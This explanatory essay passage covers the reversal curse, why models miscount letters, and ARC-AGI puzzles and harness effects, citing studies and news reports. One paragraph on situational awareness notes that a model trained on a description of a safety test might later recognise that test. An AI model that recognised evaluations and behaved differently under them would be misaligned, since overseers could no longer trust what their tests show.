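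*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when masked training repairs the curse. In its largest set of made-up facts, training included all 40,000 possible statements except the reverses of 200 facts. Models trained to predict the next token failed almost completely on these reverses, while models trained with masking got at least 99.5% right. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, masked training reached 86.4% with BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and 45.0% with Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model that first read a version of each sentence with gaps. Because the models differ, these scores don't show which kind of masking is better.

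The researchers then repeated the training but never placed a gap over the source, the entity that comes first in the fact and is the answer to the reverse question. Reverse accuracy dropped to 0% on every dataset where they could run this test. The training data still included tens of thousands of examples of facts in both directions, and the model still had gaps to fill, but it was not trained to produce these particular answers.

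Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity when it recalled a fact with its activity when it recalled the reverse. The two were no closer than they were for unrelated facts, though they should have been if the model stored one record of each fact and could retrieve it in either direction. They also looked for a standard step from any fact to its reverse by training a simple classifier to recognise such steps. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't tell the step to the reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. In the masked models, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

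This suggests that the repaired models store the two directions as separate entries. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier could only find linear relationships, so a nonlinear link between the entries might exist. The experiment without source gaps is stronger evidence because it shows a change in behaviour.

These results are more consistent with those on diffusion models than they may seem. Masked training does transfer to a new word order, from filling a gap before the film to filling one after it, but only for facts where the model has already been trained to produce A from B.

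A decisive test would repair the model on some facts, teach it new ones in the ordinary way and in one direction only, then ask for the new ones in reverse. In the experiments with reversed text, masking, diffusion and the identity bridge, the researchers tested the same facts they had applied the repair to. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) comes closer to this test. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason over facts in its weights. This training uses 30 invented people, and its answers include none of the names that answer the test questions. A model that succeeds must have learned a way of searching its memory that works for people it hasn't practised on.

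### Latent learning and two-step recall

Psychologists call learning latent when it shows only once it becomes useful, as when a rat explores a maze without a reward and later takes the shortest route to food. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models. In training, a model learns whatever helps it predict a text, but it often can't use the same information for a later task, and the reversal curse is the clearest case of this. When the text is in its context, the model can usually use the information for whatever the user asks.

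Their other tests suggest that the problem is wider than word order in simple sentences. One uses comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which implies that glon are less dangerous. Another uses an invented hierarchy, in which "gruds" are a type of "abmes" and so share the properties of abmes. On the comparisons, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that masked training reached 60.2% with BERT-Large but only 16.7% with Gemma. A repair that does well on the celebrity task can therefore do much worse on a closely related one.

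Models have a related difficulty combining two learned facts. Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that Alice's husband is Bob and that Bob was born in Lima. To say where Alice's husband was born without writing out intermediate steps, it must retrieve "Bob" internally and then use it to retrieve his birthplace. Training on either fact alone gives it no practice at this. Ma and colleagues took the identity bridge from Lin and colleagues, who had used it for this problem. With the extra sentences, models could combine two facts after training only on single ones. A plausible reason is that "The name of Bob is Bob" connects Bob as an answer with Bob as the start of a new question.

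Ma and colleagues prove that, in their simple network, reversal with an identity bridge is the same problem as another kind of inference from stored facts. For example, a model learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, and must infer that Mike speaks Japanese. This connection partly supports the first view, because several failures with different names may come from one weakness in how models use what they have learned. But it also suggests that a good repair for one of them might help with the others.

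Written reasoning helps with some of these more than others. For the question about Alice's husband, the model can write "Bob" and continue from there, with both steps in the direction it was trained on. A reverse question has no such starting point, so the model has to guess candidates and check them.

Putting the original text back in the prompt is a more reliable solution. Lampinen and colleagues propose an episodic memory, which stores past experiences and retrieves them when they are relevant. A search tool does much the same. A search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds a page about Tom Cruise whichever name comes first on it, and even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse a fact that was in its prompt. The reversal curse is therefore a minor problem for most single-fact questions if a product has search. It matters more when nobody knows what to search for. For example, a doctor has to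 work out the disease from the symptoms, but textbooks mostly list symptoms under each disease. Case reports do start with the symptoms, but there may be few reports of a rare disease.

### What models can infer from their training data

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came across the curse while working on an earlier study of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, rather than while looking for embarrassing errors. Situational awareness depends heavily on what a model can work out from training documents that aren't in its prompt. For instance, a model might be trained on a description of a safety test and later recognise the test when given it. The experiment with reversed instructions bears directly on this ability, since those models had been trained on what to answer but could not connect it to the question.

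Relying on the curse as protection would be risky. It blocks an inference only if the training text never states the fact in the other order, and Berglund and colleagues note that large training sets often contain useful information in both orders. The curse also weakens when a model reasons at length or can search. It may be most useful to safety researchers as a warning about tests. If a model can't answer a question about B, a researcher might conclude that it doesn't know the fact, even though it could readily produce the same fact when the question starts from A.

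### Order in human memory

People have trouble with reversed order too. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and researchers have found in many experiments that lists are harder to recall in reverse. Li and Lewandowsky found in 1995 that changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different processes. Other primates often fail to transfer what they have learned in one temporal order to the opposite order.

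These findings make it harder to argue that storing a fact in one direction rules out intelligence. But Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one in GPT-3, which was trained on 30 rewordings of a fact and showed no sign of having learned it in the other direction. Someone who struggles to say the alphabet backwards can still do it slowly, by reciting a few letters forwards and remembering their order. Calderon and colleagues similarly compare models that recover a fact by reasoning to a person with a name on the tip of their tongue.

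## Why models miscount letters and how far the errors persist

The reversal curse has a fairly well-understood cause, but researchers still disagree about why models miscount letters. If the only reason is that models receive text as tokens instead of individual letters, we can learn little from the errors beyond how the software splits up text. If models are also bad at counting, they should make similar errors in tasks where the splitting makes no difference.

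### From letters to tokens

Many developers build their tokeniser by byte-pair encoding, which *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes as repeated merging. A program starts with a large collection of text divided into single characters. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, which is about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o.

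Suppose the collection consists of "berry" five times, "raw" four times, "merry" three times, "straw", "her" and "stop" twice each, and "dry" and "saw" once each. The most common pair is "e" followed by "r", which occurs ten times, so the program merges it first.

| Merge | Pair | New unit | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | er | 10 |
| 2 | r + y | ry | 9 |
| 3 | er + ry | erry | 8 |
| 4 | a + w | aw | 7 |
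| 5 | r + aw | raw | 6 |
| 6 | b + erry | berry | 5 |
| 7 | s + t | st | 4 |

The tokeniser splits a new word by applying the merges in the same order. "Strawberry" doesn't occur in this collection, but the seven merges turn it into "st", "raw" and "berry", the same split as GPT-4o's real tokeniser.

The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. If "berry" were number 7,012, nothing about 7,012 would show that it stands for two r's. The model has to learn this during training, for instance from texts that spell words out. Only then can it add up the r's in each token:

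r(st) + r(raw) + r(berry) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

People can also make mistakes when counting letters across tokens. Conde and colleagues list the tokens of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", with one, one and two r's, which would make four instead of three. In the middle of a sentence, GPT-4o receives the whole word as one token, so it has no separate counts to add. To answer correctly, it must have learned that this token contains three r's.

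Tokenisers differ between companies. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from four to nine tokens, depending on the tokeniser. They also found that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models share one tokeniser. So if GPT-5 counts letters better than GPT-4o, the improvement must come from something else, such as different training or more reasoning before it answers.

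### Giving each letter its own token

If models miscount because tokens hide the letters, they should count much better when each letter is a separate token. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this on GPT-4o mini, with tools switched off, in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They couldn't change the model's tokeniser, so they changed the text. They generated random strings of a's and b's, which the tokeniser normally groups into chunks of two to four letters, and separated the letters with spaces, commas or quotation marks. Only the version with both commas and quotation marks gave every letter its own token.

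The model either answered immediately or followed instructions to write a running count after each letter. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly.

| How the string appeared | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, immediate | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
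| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Commas and quotation marks | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model kept a running count, separating the letters raised its accuracy on the longer strings from 2.0% to 56.1%. When it had to answer immediately, separation raised accuracy only from 6.4% to 7.9%, and random guessing would have scored 3% to 4%. So the model needed both separated letters and the chance to count step by step.

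For long unbroken strings, the model was less accurate when it kept a running count than when it answered immediately. To keep a running count, it must first work out which letters each chunk contains, and a mistake about one chunk carries into every later total. Whenever the model miscounted these strings, it counted too few a's, as one would expect if it overlooked letters inside chunks such as "abaa".

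The experiment doesn't isolate tokenisation completely, because a string with commas also looks more like a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested only with a running count, did best with plain commas. In the longer strings, it counted the a's correctly 91.4% of the time with plain commas, 87.3% with commas and quotation marks, and 50.6% when the strings were unbroken. The researchers suspect that the quotation marks made its working too long.

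Some letters were also harder to count than others. In strings of 80 to 100 letters, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time but e's only 51.9%. Each letter had its own token, so the difference can't come from tokens hiding individual letters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tokens for common letters carry more associations, which interfere with counting, but this is a guess.

### Letters that repeat

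Ordinary words are easier in one respect than strings of a's and b's, because models have seen many words spelled out. Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 English words and asked how often each letter occurred in each. They marked an answer wrong if any letter count was wrong. GPT-4o did best, getting 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong.

The models usually identified which letters a word contained. They rarely included letters that weren't there, and their counts were mostly right for letters that occurred once. Errors were much more common when a letter occurred two or three times, and the counts were then usually too low.

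The researchers measured how strongly the errors correlated with several features of the words, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with the number of tokens was weak, between 0.14 and 0.30 depending on the model. The correlation with the number of repeated letters (the word's length minus the number of different letters in it) was higher, between 0.45 and 0.72. Common words were no easier than rare ones, so seeing a word more often in training didn't seem to help.

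There is good evidence that models have trouble adding up letters, separate from the problems tokens cause. A model might know that the token "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two. Such a model should find a letter that occurs twice in a word easier to count when the two copies are in different tokens, because it only has to add one and one. Fu and colleagues tested letters that occur exactly twice and found about the same error rates whether the copies were in the same token or in different ones.

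Fu and colleagues suggest that models might also tend to answer zero or one, since most letters occur in a word once or not at all, which would explain why they undercount repeated letters. This tendency might also explain some of the strange conversations people shared in 2024. For example, Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) reproduces the writer John Scalzi's account of getting a chatbot to agree that "strawberry" has three r's. When he asked again in the same conversation, it gave the wrong number again. The correct answer was already in context, which is usually enough to overcome the reversal curse.

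### Counting whole items

Lists allow a cleaner test of counting because the model doesn't need to know how the items are spelled. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on counting the items in lists of three to fifteen. Some lists contained common words, and others random strings of letters and digits that took about four times as many tokens per item.

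All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, for example, got 92% of the random-string lists right but only 70% of the common-word lists. Since the random strings contain more tokens, extra tokens don't make counting harder in general. The researchers note that the random strings may be easier to tell apart, which could hide a loss of accuracy from the extra tokens. Counting items also doesn't require looking inside them, so the result doesn't show that tokens are harmless for counting letters.

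The wrong answers formed patterns that splitting can't easily explain. Several Qwen models and one Gemma model tended to give an even number when the correct count was odd. In one comparison, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model always counted lists of ten correctly but got lists of eleven right only 5% of the time, often answering twelve. Llama models mostly undercounted.

In many of these cases, the model's internal activity still contained the correct number. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the true count from that activity. When a model answered wrongly, the probe was right 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled answers. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) cites a similar result for letters by Datta and colleagues, who found that models compute the count in their early layers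 and suppress it in the last few.

A probe can find information that the model cannot use, so these results don't prove that the correct answer was available to the model. They do suggest that changing the last stage of computation might fix the errors without changing how the model takes in text. But Ait Hou and colleagues found no easy fix. Changing the strength of one late component fixed about 20% of the Qwen model's errors on odd-length lists but only 5.5% of the Gemma model's, although both made the same kind of mistake. In the Qwen model, one version of the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

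These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Dai and Fan gave an even simpler task to 205 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model had to count the identical items in a row, such as the letter a repeated and separated by commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, Fable 5 reached 317, and the highest was 627. Beyond a model's capacity, its accuracy usually collapsed within a short range of lengths.

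Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in capacity was zero, even though the reasoning versions typically used 224 times as many tokens. They argue that a note such as "37 so far" is useful only if the model can find the 37th item again, which is hard when all the items look the same. This is less of a problem when counting the letters in a word, because the model can write each letter next to its running count.

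Capacities this high make it unlikely that current models miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they can't count to three. The capacity depends on the symbols, and one leading model counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Still, most words have fewer than 19 letters. If such a model miscounts the letters in a short word, it more likely misidentified the letters in a token or answered without spelling the word out.

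### Training GPT-4o on 7,790 words

Conde and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 7,790 words, each labelled with the number of r's it contains, without changing the tokeniser. On another 7,790 words, the original model made 1,188 errors and the trained model made 57, a reduction of 95%.

They also trained separate copies of GPT-4o to count a's and m's, and tested each copy on all three letters. The table gives the share of words each model got wrong.

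| Model | Counting r's | Counting a's | Counting m's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r's | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a's | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m's | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The test words were new, so the model hadn't simply memorised an answer for each training word. Conde and colleagues think it learned how many r's each token contains, which it could then apply to any word made from those tokens. But it must have learned something else too, because training on r's also removed 86% of the errors on m's, and knowing how many r's are in each token wouldn't help it count m's. The training may have taught the model to use knowledge of spelling that it already had, or to add more reliably.

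Training on a's cut errors on r's by 45%, but training on r's or m's barely helped with a's, whereas a person who learned to count r's could also count a's. The study doesn't explain why the transfer was uneven. The token for a may be unusually hard to connect with spelling, since a is also a common English word and GPT-4o mini counted it less accurately than b in the experiment with separated letters.

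Training on a few thousand examples removed nearly all the errors on a given letter without any change to the tokeniser or the model's design. This is strong evidence against a fundamental limit on counting letters in words. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model got better at related tasks, such as spelling a word backwards, or worse at unrelated ones.

An error rate of 0.74% is still high for work that depends on exact counts. If the errors were independent, someone who asked the trained model about 100 random words would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

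### Harder questions about characters

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more recent models can handle other questions about characters. It covered eight openly available models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, some of them run both with and without reasoning, for 11 settings in all. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results show what ordinary open models can do rather than the best performance possible.

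The easier tasks were finding the length of a word, checking whether it contains a given letter, recognising palindromes, and picking the longest of several words. With four worked examples in the prompt, the models of 20 billion parameters or more often scored above 90% on these tasks. In one model family, scores for finding a word's length rose with model size, from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

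The results on word length suggest that tokenisation is part of the explanation after all. Without reasoning or examples, the models gave the correct length for 97.7% of English words that were a single token, such as "terminal", so they had clearly learned how long many tokens are. They did so for only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens, though reasoning raised this to 75%. One Gemma model said "undeclared" has eleven letters instead of ten.

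Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. A better test compares English words with random strings of the same lengths. The tokeniser has few long tokens that match random strings, so each token covers about 1.9 letters on average, compared with 3.2 for English. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. The difficulty apparently comes from long tokens rather than unfamiliar sequences of letters.

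Fu and colleagues had concluded that tokenisation was not the main problem, which is compatible with the other study's finding because the two studies tested different tasks. To give a word's length, a model needs the length of every token, so long and unfamiliar tokens cause many errors. To count r's, it can ignore most of the word, and the main difficulty is finding and adding up the repeats.

Reasoning didn't always help. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B classified 95.2% of words correctly as palindromes or not when it answered immediately, but only 88.6% when it reasoned first. Reasoning made it more likely to reject real palindromes. The harm came from combining reasoning with examples, since without examples reasoning raised the score from 91.9% to 95.5%. For a Gemma model of similar size, reasoning made almost no difference on the easier tasks.

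A harder task is to find the edit distance between two words, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 89%, while no other setting scored above 43%. It uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to Roberts and colleagues, and is smaller than most of the models it beat, so its training probably explains the higher score.

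None of the models could reliably do the remaining task, which was to copy out the exact text between two given character positions in a passage of 200 to 500 words. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 6.75% of the time, and none of the others got above 0.5%. Larni and colleagues think the models can't keep track of a position across thousands of characters. This isn't a typical brittle failure, because a person would also find the task tedious and would have to count perhaps a thousand characters with a pencil. The researchers recommend using a programming language, which can do it in one short command.

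### "Strawberry", "cranberry" and "Google"

As with the voice-mode error about "seventeen", a chatbot's answer may come from a fast model, a reasoning model (OpenAI's first, o1, was apparently called "Strawberry" internally) or a model with tools. A fast chat mode gives the model little or no room to spell a word out first, so it has to answer immediately, which went badly in the experiments. A screenshot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mode produced it.

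When the ChatGPT account announced on 28 April 2026 that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", the default model for most users was still GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast model. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reports that OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports that one user answered the announcement with a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one r in "cranberry". The TechRadar journalist also got a wrong answer, and when he questioned it, ChatGPT responded that it had made a "counting error".

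TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer for "strawberry" as a special case. This is a guess, and other explanations also fit the results. By 2026 the web contained many discussions of the r's in "strawberry", most of them with the right number, so a model could have learned the answer in ordinary training. OpenAI could also have trained the model on letter counting more generally, which would have reduced the errors without removing them.

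Even a model that counts fairly well will fail on some words. If it gets 15% of words wrong, as GPT-4o did before its extra training on r's, someone who tries five words other than "strawberry" has about a 56% chance of finding an error. To detect whether "strawberry" is a special case, a tester would have to ask about many words with three r's, several times each and in the same mode. If the model did far better on "strawberry" than on all the others, the answer would probably be hard-coded or memorised.

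A month later, Google's AI search results contained similar errors. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* quotes one in its title, and TechRound lists others from a TechCrunch report. The system counted one r in "poop" and spelled "journalism" as "j o u r n a d i s m". It correctly counted one p in the American president's surname, Trump, but then spelled it "t r p u m".

These errors differ from those in the experiment with 10,000 words, where models rarely reported letters that weren't there. They also show why it matters whether a model spells the word before or after giving the count. In an example from Shopifreaks' *Google’s new AI Mode in Search is failing basic spelling tests* (2026), a user asked how many l's are in "Google". The AI answered two and then respelled the word as "Goolle". A spelling that follows the count can't help with it, and may be wrong because the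 model makes it fit the number already given.

None of these examples gives an error rate, though one user reported that short words such as "town" and "bottle" came back misspelled about two-thirds of the time. That figure is a single person's account.

TechCrunch's *Why Google's AI can't spell Google (or anything else)* (2026) reports that Google replied that "counting within words has been a known challenge for LLMs" and that it was working on a fix. Telling the model to spell each word before counting might not be enough, because a model that misspells "journalism" as "journadism" would count the letters of the misspelled word. A program that received the original word would avoid this error.

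## Whether visual puzzles test seeing, reasoning or practice

A model that miscounts letters may be struggling with the tokens or with the counting itself. Similarly, a model that fails a visual puzzle may have misread the picture, failed to work out the rule, or had too little practice with that kind of puzzle. Developers can correct a misreading with a better input format, and a lack of practice with more training. But a model that cannot work out unfamiliar rules lacks something any general intelligence would need.

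### A small ARC puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus has three versions, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The first two use grids of coloured squares. A person sees the colours, but a model usually receives a digit for each square. In this made-up puzzle, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

```
Example 1        Solution
3 3 3 3 0        3 3 3 3 0
3 0 0 3 0        3 4 4 3 0
3 3 3 3 0        3 3 3 3 0

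Example 2        Solution
3 3 3 0 3        3 3 3 0 3
3 0 0 0 3        3 0 0 0 3
3 3 3 3 3        3 3 3 3 3

Test             Solution
3 3 3 3 3 3      ?
3 0 3 0 0 0
3 3 3 3 3 3
```

Black squares turn yellow only if green fully encloses them. In the first example, the two black squares inside the green outline turn yellow. In the second, the outline has a gap at the top and nothing changes, even though two of the black squares have green somewhere to their left, to their right, above and below. The middle row of the answer is therefore 3 4 3 0 0 0. Greg Kamradt told Scientific American that each puzzle teaches the solver a small skill and then tests it.

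The digits make the shapes harder to find. A person looking at the coloured grid notices the gap at once. In the text, a square and the one below it are a whole row apart, so a model has to keep track of positions to work out which squares touch.

The answer must also be right in every square. Suppose a model gets each square right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. It would get all 18 squares of this answer right about 98% of the time, but all 900 squares of a 30-by-30 grid only about 41% of the time. A model can therefore use the right rule and still fail most puzzles of that size on its first attempt.

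### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that replaces the grids with turn-based games. The player sees a screen of coloured squares, chooses an action and sees what changes. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

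Kamradt justifies the change by arguing that a question with a single answer cannot test exploration or planning. Existing video games would also be unsuitable, because models' training data may include descriptions of them, and developers can build their own knowledge of a famous game into a system.

A system must solve a level efficiently to earn full marks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a system that needs more actions counts as less efficient. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that beating the baseline earns no bonus and that later levels count for more.

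### What Chollet claims

In a post on Bluesky in January 2025, François Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on practised skills. He wrote that failing it signifies "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". Passing shows that a system has some fluid intelligence, but gives little indication of how much, or of how close the system is to a person.

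Chollet never claimed that a system that passes ARC is an AGI, so a high score does not refute him, although people sometimes treat it as a refutation. His claim about failure does need defending, since it holds only if nothing except a lack of fluid intelligence would make a capable system fail.

### From 3% to 91%

Kamradt says that for five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks, came nowhere near solving ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's first reasoning models began to make progress in 2024, and an early version of o3 scored about 75%, at roughly $200 per puzzle.

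The foundation then introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has larger grids and more complicated rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reported that no leading model had scored above 5% on it, although comparable models scored 20% to 50% on the first version.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, competition | NVARC | 24.03% |
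| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, competition | Fields Model | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | leading models | under 1% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The competition entries are systems that researchers built for ARC, and the others are general commercial models. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A press release from the winning team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figure for Fields Model and states that the system worked without internet access. The release doesn't cover the commercial models.

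### How well people do

The foundation often says that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, which is true of people collectively. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles and solved all of them between them. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts, so the 100% figure follows from how it selected the puzzles. The average person scored 66%, according to Kamradt.

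A puzzle can meet this standard and still defeat most people. Suppose only one person in three can solve it and nine people try. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (2/3)⁹ − 9 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.86

so such a puzzle would usually stay in the test. People also spent an average of 2.3 minutes on each puzzle, which is a long time for something supposedly obvious. The gap between 66% for people and 3% for o3 was still enormous. But ARC-AGI-2 was less clear as an example of a brittle failure than counting the letters in a word, which nearly every literate adult gets right.

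The same confusion affects ARC-AGI-3. People can finish all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average tester would have scored 48%. Much of the gap comes from the scoring. About half of the people who complete a level need more actions than the median, so they lose points, and people who don't complete it lose more. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, and its estimate applies to the public games, whereas the scores in the table come from unpublished games.

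### One model, two harnesses

In spring 2026, the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why both scored below 1% on the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation found three recurring error patterns. In July, OpenAI's researchers looked at runs by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and found a more mundane problem: the harness kept making the model forget.

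The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen can have 4,096 squares (64 × 64), so even at one character per square, the record could hold at most 42 full screens.

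The researchers changed two settings so that the system kept its reasoning and summarised old material, a method called compaction, instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The original settings may therefore have caused some errors in GPT-5.5's runs too, though OpenAI did not repeat the experiment on that model.

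The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's response that its standard setup excludes company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with and without such settings. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

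| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter gives the model no information about the games, so the same model must have been able to work out nearly all of them. In the Standard harness, it apparently lost part of what it had learned between moves. That loss might also explain why the model scored worse with low reasoning than with none. A model that can't reason privately may put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps, but the foundation doesn't say whether this happened.

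The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Deciding what to write down is a skill that many jobs depend on. But the people who set the baseline could remember their earlier moves, and nobody has measured how well they would have done with only their own notes to rely on at each move. The Standard harness is therefore fairer for comparing models with each other than with people.

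News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. The two settings had raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points. A better model and a better memory both made a large difference, and the headline figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

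The gap between harnesses persists in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without, Faisal reports, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Gemini's result shows that other companies' models can be tested with their own adapters, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the adapter as software that OpenAI's rivals cannot use.

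A harness can also supply the intelligence a test is supposed to measure. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored under 1% on the official test, reached 97.1% on one familiar game with a hand-built harness. The foundation excludes such harnesses from its main ranking because part of the score reflects the work of the people who wrote them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists them separately, and a system called Tycho had reached 100% on the public games there by 29 July. Anyone can study those games while building a harness, so Tycho's score is much weaker evidence than a score on hidden games.

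### Misreading the grid

Some people who follow these tests blame many of the failures on perception. They argue that models could solve ordinary ARC puzzles fairly early, and that the puzzles models still got wrong mostly had very large grids or were also hard for people. They think ARC-AGI-3 made the perception problem worse because a player has to interpret a long series of screens.

This is plausible for the grids, where one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. It explains much less about the games. Sol saw each screen as text in both of OpenAI's settings, yet its score tripled from one to the other. Astra's notes recorded the exact coordinates of objects and controls, so it was clearly reading the screens well. Earlier models may have read them badly, but we can't tell from total scores.

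Researchers can separate the causes by testing one step at a time. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues did this for questions about photographs in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026). They gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters nearly 7,000 questions, such as what area an insect is native to. To answer that question, a model has to recognise the insect and know its native range.

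The researchers asked the model whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, then asked the same about three other species. They counted the moth as recognised only if the model answered yes to the right name and no to the other three. If the model recognised the moth but gave the wrong area, they asked about the area again, this time naming the moth. A correct answer then meant that the model had learned the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture, while a wrong answer meant that it probably hadn't learned the fact.

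Every model failed in more than one way, with some failures coming before recognition and others after it. When Vo and colleagues predicted the type of failure from a model's internal activity and applied the matching remedy, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. They caution that their categories describe how a model responds to these checks and don't prove what caused an error. They also deliberately made the images in one category unreadable, so the study doesn't show how often models misread ordinary photographs.

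The same approach would work for ARC. A tester could ask a model which squares are green, then tell it the rule and ask it to apply that rule to a new grid. A model that couldn't name the colours would have trouble reading the grid. If a model could apply a rule it was given but couldn't find one itself, Chollet's explanation would be much stronger.

Conversely, success on ARC shows very little about vision. Without code, Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all the rope-tracing and other picture questions from July 2026. Five months later, Fable 5.2 had the highest reported score on the ARC games in the Standard harness. The newer model may also have become better at reading pictures, but its ARC score is no evidence of that, because it received the games as digits.

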